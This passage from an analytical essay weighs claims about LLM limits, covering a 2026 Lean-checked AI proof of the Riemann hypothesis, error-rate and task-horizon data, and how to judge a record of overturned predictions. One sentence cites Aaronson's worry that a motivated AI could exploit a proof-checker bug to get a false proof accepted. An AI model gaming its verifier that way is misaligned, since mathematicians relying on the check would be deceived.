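How much of the progress came from scale mostly doesn't matter for predicting whether a limit will still be there in two years. Companies will use whatever works, and hardly anyone still sells models without reasoning or tools, so a forecast that holds only for those models is of little use. The source of the progress does matter for guessing which limits will fall next. Pretraining improves a model at nearly everything people write about, while reinforcement learning of the kind behind o1 needs problems with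 answers that a program can check. If most of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, progress is likely to be fast in mathematics and programming, and less certain in work that nobody knows how to grade.

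## Research mathematics and reliability in ordinary use

In the autumn of 2026, the strongest evidence yet against the claimed limits of language models came from mathematics, where a computer can check the work. The critics' best evidence now comes from ordinary use, where people need the first answer to be right and often can't tell whether it is.

### Expectations before the proof

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, describes how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve it. Marcus did not quite claim that no LLM ever could, but a year earlier he had written that an LLM would "never, ever" arrive at a complete and reliable representation of multiplication. It would be surprising if a system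 with that defect produced new number theory.

People who weren't critical of LLMs also expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to take much longer. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the central estimate on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 days before the proof. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

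Some people had also named the problem in advance as a warning sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, argues that this sets the result apart from earlier ones. When AI solves one of many famous problems, that problem may just have been easy for AI. This selection effect, the reverse of the one in the failure lists, is much weaker when people chose the problem years earlier.

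### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

If every whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, there would be about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count up to *n* never differs from this kind of estimate by more than about √*n* (a million when *n* is a trillion) times a slowly growing factor. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeros of a function called zeta. Apart from some that are easy to describe, these zeros all lie in a strip of width one, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip are on its center line.

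In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude work on the problem. Scientific American reports that people did little more than encourage it with phrases like "keep going" while it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other Claude agents to vet its approaches. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic says a by-product of the work raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis, since even a share of 100% would allow rare exceptions. The proof in November took a different approach, so it doesn't contradict him.

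In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about polynomials. His later announcement of the Riemann proof includes a timeline that starts on October 6, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on November 16.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses functions with zeros repeated many times. Finding such zeros involves derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. He and Claude then looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in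 for one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain about √*X* long. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

By this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude worked out much of how to proceed. Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that outsiders can't check this division of labor because Anthropic hasn't released the full logs. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

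### How Lean checked it

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called a kernel checks every inference. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but someone must still check that it proves the right statement and that the kernel isn't faulty.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof within a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the raw proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself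 and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the remaining worry in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title mocks "stochastic parrots", a term for LLMs that critics introduced in 2021. Aaronson notes that bugs in the kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1 in the past, and that a motivated AI could probably exploit such a flaw. He still bet that the Riemann Hypothesis proof would stand. Two of the checkers used the next day largely answer his worry, because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

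### Did it take a brilliant mathematician?

Two days after the announcement, Marcus replied that the solution had required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it alone.

The failed attempt in August supports him, since Claude then had encouragement but no expert steering. But the comparison isn't clean, because the October results came in between and Alpöge probably had a stronger model. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but guesses that it is some of both (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

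In general, though, there is now little support for the claim that LLMs need guidance to produce new mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 377 results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta report that contrasts this release, in which most results came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work.

Another example appeared the day after Marcus's reply, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The method uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Whether such a method existed had been an open problem for decades, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife had spent about two years on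 it. The three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, on the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Aaronson doesn't say how much human guidance either system had, but it is harder to credit one gifted person when two companies released proofs on the same day.

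Marcus may still be right about the Riemann hypothesis. His claim about what current AI could not have done alone is a new claim about AI's limits, and researchers could test it by giving a later model a problem of similar standing to solve without help.

### How much depends on Lean?

Marcus also argued that Alpöge and Claude relied on resources that other fields lack: Lean and the two million lines of Mathlib, which hundreds if not thousands of people wrote over many years. The proof does build directly on Mathlib. But models can now write such libraries themselves. In August, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job that people had expected to take years. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, over five times the size of Mathlib, including proofs of 30,300 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on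 priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Claude could, however, draw on Mathlib and two smaller projects that people had written.

The checking matters more than the library. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, explains that with Lean a system can try any number of approaches, discard the ones that fail, and use each verified result as a step toward the next. Aaronson observed on November 20 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. So models that can solve open problems still write convincing but incorrect proofs. This fits Marcus's view well, and he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

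Marcus's remarks on the proof's quality have held up less well. He called it hardly elegant at 250,000 pages, the figure Alpöge had given in his announcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the next day that the number was a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still extremely long. But on November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. That version also passed Rubinstein's checks.

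### Will it transfer to other fields?

Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Fable 5, the version of Claude that helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, was a general-purpose model that Anthropic's customers could use for email and programming. The comparison fits the method better, a long search with a perfect way to check answers, because most work has no such check.

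The two camps disagree less on this point than it seems. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", which excludes much of what Marcus has in mind, such as medicine and business. But testable work extends well beyond mathematics. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and an attack on a computer system either succeeds or fails. Häggström names software engineering and cybersecurity as the other two fields where AI advanced tremendously over the past year, and neither depends on Mathlib.

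Neuroskeptic points out that a lack of mathematical proofs almost never holds biology back, and that biological data never give perfect confidence. A model can propose a thousand explanations for a disease as easily as a thousand lemmas, but each explanation may take months to test by experiment, and the result may be ambiguous. Better mathematics should help physics sooner than biology, since getting the mathematics right is a large part of physics.

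### Should a proof give understanding?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the result because they think a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. With 17 million lines of code, mathematicians have to rely on the software and the people who ran it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust each other's results outside their own specialties. But they still think a proof is special because mathematicians can go back and check the argument themselves.

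Experts share part of this concern. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide for human readers reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Aaronson expects that explaining and reconstructing the ideas will probably take years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also argues that the practical value of OpenAI's October papers depends on somebody understanding the ideas in them, unless people are happy to leave that understanding to AI as well.

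But a proof that nobody understands is still worth something. Mathematicians have published hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and all of them now hold without the "if". The objection also doesn't apply to all mathematics by AI. One of OpenAI's October results showed that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the center line. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros almost 1/2 away. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Several mathematicians also quickly verified the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

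De Toffoli and Duede are mainly saying what mathematicians should want from a proof. They may well be right, but it doesn't follow that an LLM can't do mathematics. Before 2026, anyone who said that AI would never prove the Riemann hypothesis presumably meant that it would never settle whether the hypothesis is true, and AI has since settled that question.

### How often models are wrong

Marcus ended his reply with a different complaint, that current AI "still isn't trustworthy enough" for many applications. Testing this requires error rates, which depend heavily on the questions and on whether the model may decline to answer.

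SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions chosen because earlier models tended to get them wrong. In 2025 OpenAI used it to illustrate Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. Ranking the two models by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

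Because SimpleQA is deliberately hard, neither figure shows how often a typical user gets a false answer. OpenAI also tested its models on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, and found at least one major factual error in 22% of responses from o3, 4.8% from GPT-5 with reasoning and 11.6% from GPT-5 without reasoning. The rate for reasoning models fell by more than three-quarters within a few months, but about one response in 20 still contained a major error. These are a developer's figures for its own products. The models are also more than a year old, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

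The newer models still make mistakes that are surprising given their achievements. When somebody asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and warned that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest error was not treating the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist. Many people would have wondered why someone was asking. The low number alone is more forgivable, since hardly anyone expected the proof. In October 2026, an LLM still solved far fewer simple block-stacking problems after researchers renamed the terms. Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

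### Task length at 50% and at 80%

METR's time horizons, the subject of one of the bets, measure reliability more directly. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths, counted in human working time. If *h* is the model's horizon at 50% success, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is roughly

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*),

where *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this equal to 80% gives a length of *h*/4^(1/*k*). With a small *k*, the model can manage some very long tasks and still fail a fair number of short ones.

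METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Its estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, were 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and 32 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days later, reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. By these estimates, the length of tasks that a model could do half the time grew much more than the length of tasks it could do fairly reliably.

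METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5's longer horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Looking over a longer period, METR found in March 2025 that both horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Reliability has therefore improved about as fast as the longer horizon, but from a lower starting point.

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.58, and at that value the curve reaches 95% success only for tasks of about two minutes. One shouldn't take the two-minute figure literally, because METR didn't design its tasks to measure such high success rates, and a few faulty tasks could account for much of the gap. Still, it shows how a model that can often do half a day's work may be unsafe to leave unsupervised on a series of small jobs.

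### Why a model can solve a famous problem and fail an easy one

Much of the answer is that a proof needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct argument on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and a checker rejects all the wrong ones, 500 attempts will produce a correct argument with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Suppose that a much better model answers customers' questions correctly 99% of the time, and nobody checks its answers. The chance that it answers 500 questions without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So a model that nearly always fails can look more impressive than one that nearly always succeeds. Real attempts aren't independent, and no number of them helps if the chance of success is zero. But a long search can tolerate many failures, as the August run on the Riemann hypothesis did with its 650 failed ideas.

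People also judge a question's difficulty by how hard it is for people. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Torres, noted that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone knows all of that work, but training on the published literature exposes a model to much of it. A question that people find easy may instead depend on the letters inside a token, the details of a picture, or something about the situation that nobody wrote down.

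The amount of effort differs too. Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for weeks with an expert, while a free chatbot may spend a second or two on a question about train times.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, observes that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, and calls this a coincidence because companies were training their models for both. It seems less of a coincidence given that reinforcement learning needs answers a program can check. A laboratory can verify a million proofs overnight, but finding out whether a million pieces of business advice were good takes longer.

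### Is "not reliably" the old claim?

Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that GPT-3 was unreliable, because its success depended so much on the wording of the question. Marcus is therefore applying an old standard when he now says that models aren't trustworthy enough, not replacing one they have met.

But in 2020 and 2022 he used the unreliability as evidence for a stronger claim, that the models had no understanding of the world. That argument holds only if the failures come from a missing ability. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time evidently has the ability in some form. Its other answers could be wrong because of faulty knowledge, a misread question, too little effort or a habit of guessing, and developers know ways to reduce each of these.

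The two claims also need different evidence. One correct proof of an open conjecture refutes the claim that LLMs can't prove open conjectures, but no single success or failure can settle whether they are unreliable. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses people who respond to each result by naming the next thing AI can't do of playing a "neverending shell game". This criticism fits someone who moves from "LLMs can't do mathematics" to "LLMs can't do it without help", but it is unfair to someone who asks how often a medical answer is wrong, because the patient needs to know that regardless of progress in number theory.

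Marcus's reliability claim, as worded, is almost impossible to disprove, because any given error rate will be too high for some applications. He could make it testable by naming a task, an acceptable error rate and a date, such as at most one serious error per 1,000 answers to patients' questions about drug interactions by the end of 2028. Pharmacists also make mistakes in this work, so their error rate would be a natural threshold.

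## How to weigh a record of overturned limits

Critics have often claimed that LLMs would never do some task, and the next version of a model has often done it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that, given this record, we should probably doubt new claims of this kind by default.

Predicting that a claimed limit will be overturned because earlier ones were is an induction from past cases. Its strength depends on how many past cases there are, how people came to know about them, and how much the new case resembles them.

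### Sixty years of claimed limits

The AI researcher Lawrence Chan made the historical case in June 2025 in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a review of Apple's paper on the Tower of Hanoi. He called the paper the latest in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, and gave six examples from memory.

The oldest example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. With two inputs, it can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. The output must be 1 when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a*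 + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and more training can't fix this.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output is 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. According to *Chapter 9*, a set of university course notes on the book, the theorems were correct, but AI researchers read so much into them that they almost abandoned neural networks for over a decade.

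Chan's later examples include Marcus's argument from the 1990s and 2000s that networks without built-in structure can't learn important aspects of language. Until the mid-2010s, statistical learning theorists also argued that neural networks are hard to train in the worst case. More recently, critics have called LLMs "stochastic parrots" and argued that they can't learn cause and effect from statistics. Chan notes the standard replies that networks now have many layers, that the field moved to designs with more structure, and that LLMs answer causal questions with a consistency that memorization alone doesn't explain.

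Forecasters have underestimated AI too. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). AI reached that score in July 2025. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 forecasts, so a single miss could be bad luck. But the forecasts for the MATH benchmark were also far too low, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

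The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for this kind of induction. If all *n* cases so far have gone the same way, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all six of Chan's examples count as failed limits, the chance is 7/8, or about 88%. But the rule assumes that the six are a fair sample of all limit claims and that we know nothing that sets the next one apart, and neither assumption is true here.

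### What counts as a failed limit?

Minsky and Papert's theorem that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or" is still true. Researchers built other networks instead. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) describes how similar criticisms, based on the computational limits of the neural networks of their day, "vanished" when researchers devised more sophisticated models.

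The history is therefore good evidence that some later system will do the task, but much weaker evidence that the critic was wrong about the kind of system they were criticizing. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a new ability mostly needs the first conclusion, while the argument about whether scale is enough depends on the second.

Other claims seem to have failed only because people misread them. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, discusses an influential argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. If "meaning" is the relation between language and a reality outside it, this follows almost by definition. Bowman points out that it implies nothing about how well such a system will do on tasks that consist entirely of text. Even an excellent translation program works without meaning in this sense. Yet researchers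 have cited the argument as if it explained particular failures of current models. A better score on those tasks refutes only that use of the argument.

### The claims that people remember

People remember a confident prediction that turned out wrong, especially one by somebody famous, but they have little reason to mention a claim that still holds. Suppose critics made 100 claims about what language models cannot do, and 50 of them failed. If people remember 80% of the failed claims but only 10% of the ones that held, they will recall 40 that failed and five that held. It will then seem that 89% of such claims fail, when the real figure is 50%.

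Some limits have lasted without attracting much attention. Two that would not appear on a list of embarrassing predictions are the trouble that ordinarily trained models have with reversing a fact and the low ARC scores of LLMs without reasoning training.

Nobody has counted all the claims. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs. They found 14,648 papers on the subject from 2022 to early 2025, and by the end of that period such papers made up more than 30% of all LLM papers. Reasoning was the most common topic, followed by generalization, hallucination, bias and security.

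Most of these papers don't claim a lasting limit, though. Kostikova and colleagues had people read a sample of 445 abstracts, of which 277 mentioned a limitation. Of those, 169 (61%) mentioned it only briefly, for example to justify a new method, and only nine were entirely about limitations. A paper can also report accurately that current models do something badly without predicting anything about later ones. To find how often predictions of lasting limits fail, someone would have to identify those predictions and test a random sample of them on current models.

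### Tasks at the edge of ability

Critics also tend to choose tasks just beyond what the best models can do, since an error is more striking in a model that almost seems competent. Those are the tasks the next models are most likely to master. If every task critics chose required 5 to 15 points more on a capability index than the best model had, and the best score rose by 14 points a year, all of these limits would fall within about 13 months, even if progress were going to stop for good 60 points further up. A long run of quick successes is therefore weak evidence about tasks much harder than any critics have tried.

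Failures are just as hard to interpret. Bowman considers test sets made only of questions that a particular model got wrong. Such a set can be built for any model that makes mistakes, and the model will score zero on it. Similar models will also do badly. Even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority about the right answer, and would score zero on a test made only of those questions.

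Alexander and Marcus both expected the next model to fail in new ways. Alexander wrote in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that Marcus had "failed to provide evidence for his position", whether or not the position was right.

### Old models in new papers

Many claims about limits have also been overturned because researchers tested models that were already out of date. Bowman looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analyzed pretrained language models and found none that studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have used in almost the same way scored 96%.

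The delay is still common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers that tested LLMs in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate, and it was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

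The exact gap is uncertain because few papers state when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers in their analysis that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose newer models, so the true gap for the other papers could be larger.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If such a paper says that AI can't do something, the claim may already be false when it is published. It will later look like a limit that newer models overcame, although the best model at the time never had it. But Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. They also didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many results would change with a better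 model.

### A Bayesian example

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a result should change our minds. To update the odds we give one explanation over another, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a new model correctly answers a question from an old list of failures. It may have the ability the question was supposed to test (general competence), or its developers may have trained it on the published questions and close variants (patching). As an invented example, say a competent model gets 95% of the old prompts right and a patched one gets 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so one correct answer barely favors competence over patching.

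More old prompts add little evidence. GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts Alexander had used correctly. If we treat the prompts as independent, the likelihood ratio in favor of competence is (0.95/0.90)¹⁵, or about 2.25. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give competence a probability of 69%.

On fresh tests, the two explanations lead to very different expectations. Suppose that a competent model gets 90% of new questions right and a patched one gets 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of competence by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Nine right out of ten therefore gives

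1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40.

A skeptic who began with only a 10% belief in competence should then raise it to about 82%.

| Right answers on ten fresh tests | Odds of competence against patching, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 to 18 |
| 7 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 9 | 40 to 1 |
| 10 | 357 to 1 |

So we can learn far more from ten new questions than from 15 old ones, provided the ten are independent. If they are the same puzzle with different names, a model that fails one will probably fail most of them, and we may learn little more from the whole set than from a single question.

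The example also leaves out practice on similar problems, which *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues can raise a score without improving general reasoning. If a model with this kind of practice gets 85% of fresh questions right, a competent model is only about 1.1 times as likely as the practiced one to get nine out of ten. Telling the two apart requires problems that look different but need the same ability.

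We can do the same calculation for the record of failed limits. Suppose that ten claimed limits out of ten fell within three years, and consider three views about why:

- critics usually find lasting limits, so only 30% should fall that quickly
- critics mostly pick tasks at the edge of ability, and lasting limits exist further out, so 75% should fall
- there are no lasting limits, so 90% should fall

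The ten cases favor the third view over the first by (0.9/0.3)¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. They favor it over the second by only (0.9/0.75)¹⁰, or about 6 to 1. If people remember the ten cases because the limits fell, both numbers are too high. The record is therefore a very good reason not to simply trust a critic who says a failure will last, but only a modest reason to think that no failure will last.

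### Moving the goalposts

People often accuse critics of moving the goalposts when they respond to each success with a harder test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two interpretations. Critics may be changing the definition of intelligence whenever a machine passes the current test, apparently to exclude the machine. Or they may be revising the tests because they now understand intelligence better.

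The second interpretation is often reasonable. Nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so any single test can turn out to have an easier solution than its designer expected. Calling a system generally intelligent is also a broad claim, and the lack of one important ability is enough to refute it, even if the critic thought of that ability only recently.

It is harder to defend a critic who cited a particular failure as evidence and then dismisses a later success at the same task. In 2022 Marcus replied to Alexander that the examples had only ever been symptoms of a general weakness. But a doctor who took a fever as a sign of infection should take its disappearance as at least a slight sign of recovery, even though aspirin can bring a fever down while the infection continues. Your present confidence in any theory should equal the average of what it would be after a failure and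 after a success, weighted by how likely you think each result is, so if a failure would raise your confidence, a success must lower it.

The two changes don't have to be equally large. In the example above, a correct answer to an old prompt favors competence by only 1.06 to 1. A competent model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and a patched one 10%, so a wrong answer favors patching by 2 to 1. Marcus can therefore reasonably react more strongly to a surprising new failure than to a success on a prompt he published years ago, as long as he gives the successes some weight.

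A revised claim seems legitimate if the critic admits the old one failed as stated and the new one also rules out some result. It is more convincing if it follows from a reason the critic gave before the result came in. Replacing "it can't do arithmetic" with "it doesn't truly understand arithmetic" meets neither condition unless the critic says what a model without true understanding will get wrong. Optimists should meet the same standard when they revise what counts as scale.

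Some critics have openly changed their argument. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* accepts that neural networks can do well on almost any language task. It argues that their success with English can't show that English has no fixed grammatical rules, because the same networks also imitate computer code, which clearly follows such rules. A better model wouldn't refute this, because the argument is about linguistics and sets no limit on what models can do.

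Williams defends another kind of revision, which he calls responsible skepticism. Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving quickly and don't predict that progress is about to stall. They doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, and that its effects on the world will be as fast and large as some people expect. The failure of earlier claims that AI couldn't do things is only weak evidence against these doubts, which concern the speed and size of change. Williams adds that skeptics can make their strongest arguments without disputing the direction of change, and that none of these arguments is conclusive.

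Chan himself names three weaknesses that might prove fundamental. Training compute can't keep growing exponentially for long, models respond unpredictably to changes in wording, and they remain unreliable. He noted in 2025 that the last two seemed to be improving. But they are better candidates for lasting limits than a puzzle is, because people can track their trends across many models.

### Grading one skeptic's predictions

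Arguments about who has been right usually rely on a few chosen quotations. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu tried to avoid this when assessing Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. Luu had seen a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record and suspected that its author might have picked the worst examples. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favor right or wrong ones, and checked the original posts. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread and ones that were unfalsifiable.

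He also left out predictions that were almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit post counted this as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse. But OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction was correct. Luu excluded it anyway, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, can look excellent even when the only important forecast was wrong. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who is completely sure of 99 truisms and of one important prediction that turns out wrong scores 0.01.

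Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything. In 2024, Zitron argued that hallucinations had fallen as far as they would, so AI performance couldn't improve much more. He also said Google's chief executive should be fired for setting an unrealistic target of 500 million Gemini users, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that the wrong predictions continue until November 2025. After that, Luu found mostly claims that can't be tested or haven't come due. Zitron had written earlier that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time".

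This is a useful model for grading a record, but it has weaknesses. Zitron rarely gave probabilities, so Luu had to infer his confidence from angry language, which may exaggerate it. Luu graded alone, and he expects his post to contain errors. He also chose Zitron after seeing the mocking post, so we can learn very little about skeptics in general from the result. The optimists he has graded weren't much better. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of a set of his predictions came true, while Luu puts the figure for the same set at 7%. The gap is so wide that a percentage means little unless we know how the predictions were graded.

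Many of Zitron's predictions were about companies, and those should be scored separately. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue then rose by 22% in 2025. That was a bad forecast, but Meta sells advertising, so its growth is almost no evidence of whether an LLM can reason. A company's success depends on prices, competitors, interest rates and managers as well as technology. An AI company could go bankrupt with an excellent model while a rival kept selling one just as good. Luu points out that the collapse of OpenAI and Anthropic would not undo what current models can do.

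Business forecasts are also harder to settle for good than claims about what LLMs will never do. A company that is thriving this year may still fail in ten years, so someone who predicted its collapse can always say they were early. But one properly checked success permanently refutes the claim that no LLM will ever do a task.

### What a testable limit claim needs

The easiest way to improve a report of a failure is to describe the test properly. Bowman proposed in 2021 that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He asks more of reported failures than of successes because developers try to preserve successes from one model to the next and to remove failures.

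Few papers give enough detail, even now. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers on models with an extended reasoning mode and found that only 21.2% of the full texts they could check reported whether it was on. They want journals to require papers to report the exact model version and reasoning setting, and to limit their conclusions to the models tested. This would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

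Even a model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how well LLMs apply written rules, withdrew a finding in a later revision because several results for leading models did not repeat six weeks later. The prompt and test software were the same, and nobody had announced a new model version. Researchers therefore need to record the date and settings, and to repeat a surprising failure before they build an argument on it.

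A claim about future models needs more detail. Marcus predicts that at the end of 2027 people will still easily find pictures an AI can't draw. This is a good prediction to make precise because his example, five strange characters on a stage, is easy to vary. The terms below are only an illustration.

| What to specify | A possible version of the picture claim |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI model on sale to the public, with any reasoning setting |
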